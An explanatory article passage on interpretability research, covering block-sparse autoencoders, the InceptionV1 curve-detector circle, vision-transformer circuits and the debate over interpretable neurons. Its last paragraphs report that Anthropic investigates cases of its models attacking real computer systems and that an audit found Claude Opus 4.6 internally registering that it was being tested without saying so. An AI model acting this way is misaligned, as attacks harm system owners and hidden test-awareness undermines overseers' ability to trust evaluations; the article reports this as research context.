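Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block *g*, $z_g$ lists their coefficients, and # is the number of blocks whose coefficients are not all zero. One block of two directions can rebuild the whole circle and adds only one to this count. For a curve at about 53°, the block's coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8. The length of the coefficient vector, √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, shows how strongly a curve is present, and the coefficients' ratio and signs show its angle. The coefficients can be negative, because otherwise two perpendicular directions would cover only a quarter of the circle.

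Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too slow in practice, so the version the team used on InceptionV1 keeps the directions within each block perpendicular, selects the blocks with the longest coefficient vectors, and sets the coefficients of the other blocks to zero.

The team first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together a few circles, spheres and other simple shapes. Three versions of the method recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE and a practical maximum of 99%. The data followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold but leaves open whether they hold in a real network.

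### The curve circle in InceptionV1

The team then gave one block 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, and recorded its output as a drawn curve rotated through 360°. The block stayed active at every angle, and its output traced a single closed loop. To describe the loop, they used a Fourier series:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\geq1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

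where $m(\theta)$ is the block's contribution to the rebuilt activations, and $m_0$, $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed lists of numbers. The first mode, with ω = 1, completes one cycle per full turn and can distinguish every angle. The second repeats every 180°, so it is the same for an arch and a bowl, and the third repeats every 120°. The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block's output.

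A Fourier series can describe any closed loop, including random noise, so the higher modes need a baseline for comparison. The team kept the first mode of the layer's response, replaced the rest with noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block.

| Share of variation | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
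| Output of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Output with noise in place of the higher modes | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Noise cannot explain the second and third modes, which are even stronger in the original response than in the block's output. But these modes would appear even if the curve detectors were separate units, as in the older description. A unit whose response to angle θ is max(0, cos θ) has about 84% of its variation in the first mode and 15% in the second. A set of such units at evenly spaced angles would also trace a closed loop, with the same shares, and more narrowly tuned units would have more of their variation in the higher modes.

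The loop and the ten tuning curves largely describe the same responses. But if angle is one continuous feature, as the loop suggests, ten is the number of units that sample it rather than the number of separate features. A curve whose angle falls between two units' preferred angles can produce its own mixture of weaker responses, which later layers could use.

The units still matter, because each ReLU acts on one unit and each weight connects one unit to another. To find out whether later layers use the loop as a whole, researchers would have to move the activations along it and check whether the later features for circles and spirals change accordingly. The Goodfire team did not do this in InceptionV1, but they ran a similar test on SDXL, an image generator, where moving the activations within a block for pretzels changed the pretzel in the picture.

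### Blocks in a newer network

The team also applied the method to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Recording which features are active takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 2 of 100 blocks takes about 12 bits, whereas choosing 6 of 300 separate directions takes about 40. When the bits needed for the coefficients and the remaining error were included, the most compact descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions occupied about three on average. The differences between block sizes were small, so the team puts more weight on the general advantage of blocks than on any particular size.

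Some blocks in DINOv3 respond to lighting rather than to objects or their parts. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, under an artificial sun that they moved around. One block's strength varied with the amount of light reaching the object, and another responded to its shadow, whichever object they used. Both blocks came from the network's last layer, so late features do not always represent larger pieces of objects.

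### Curves and objects in transformers

Studying transformers also tests whether curve features depend on convolution. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examines three of them: one trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2 and a transformer version of CLIP. Each keeps a list of numbers for every image patch, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer. These SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so they need no penalty. The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

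The second layer of the label-trained transformer has curve features that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full circle. A feature in a later layer that detects arches is built up in stages. Colour contrasts feed a line feature, lines feed a simpler curve feature, and lines and curves together feed the arch feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order. However, the earliest transformer features depend heavily on the grid of patches. For example, one corner feature responds only if the corner lies inside a single patch.

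Colours and lines were most common in the early layers, and objects and more abstract categories in the later ones. One intermediate feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to represent the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, concepts that are difficult to recognise from a set of examples.

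To compare features with neurons, the researchers mixed the two and rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were which. Sixteen students with no expertise in the subject did the same task. Both groups rated the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. Neither group had to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph. Transformers may have more polysemantic neurons than convolutional networks, so the features' advantage could be smaller in InceptionV1.

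A test of circuits gives stronger evidence in favour of the features. The researchers kept a small set of features or neurons, replaced the rest with their typical values, and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the results were as follows:

| Network | Circuits of features | Circuits of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 94% | 61% |
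| DINOv2 | 85% | 43% |
| CLIP | 82% | 32% |

In one circuit, for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features detected green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and Granny Smiths in layer 9. In another, features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed a feature for freight cars. The graffiti feature was a false clue, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti. Silencing such features for seven classes made the network better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the false clue, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

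These circuits show which features contribute to later ones, but not how the parts must be arranged. The method averages each feature over all patches of an image, which discards its position. A wheel above a container would count the same as a wheel below it, so the freight-car circuit cannot show whether the network has learned more than a list of parts.

### The case for returning to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who led the original work on curve detectors and contributed to *Structuring Sparsity*, now thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The essay revisits the original example of superposition, the car detector that feeds into dog units. According to Cammarata, no later unit recovers the car feature from the dog units.

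Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type, but did not combine unrelated things. If this is right, the original network's design caused many of its polysemantic units, and other networks of its size need not have them.

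The best-known polysemantic unit may also have a simpler explanation. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now believes the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both. The unit's optimised pictures showed no obvious common shape, so it would be useful to test it on drawn V shapes with no other sign of a cat or car. The AlexNet unit for terriers and metal cylinders would be harder to explain by a shared shape, because its two responses depended on different circuits after pruning.

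The same news report quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models.

Much of the argument has since moved to language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A small share can therefore still be too many neurons for people to study one by one.

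The two positions are compatible for the curve units. Each unit has a fairly clear function, as Cammarata's view would predict, and the units together represent an angle that no single unit specifies. Studying individual neurons worked well for finding the curve family and tracing its wiring, but the number of neurons was a poor estimate of the number of features.

### The goal of explaining a whole network

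In 2020, the Circuits researchers hoped their work on curves would lead to an understanding of whole networks. They wrote in *Curve Detectors* that if every neuron and every circuit were meaningful, this would open "a path to completely reverse engineering and interpreting neural networks", though they already knew that some neurons were not meaningful. SAEs later offered a way to pursue the same goal with features instead of neurons.

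Two of the main research teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to specific problems on which it could measure progress. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

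Lindsey's reasons include that a complete account is difficult and that partial ones are increasingly needed. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less about how they reached an answer. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models have behaved in unwanted ways, such as attacking real computer systems, and it can do so successfully without explaining every component.

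One of the newer methods is an autoencoder that uses ordinary language as its code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions concern what an activation represents, whereas the work on curve circuits traced how the weights produce it.
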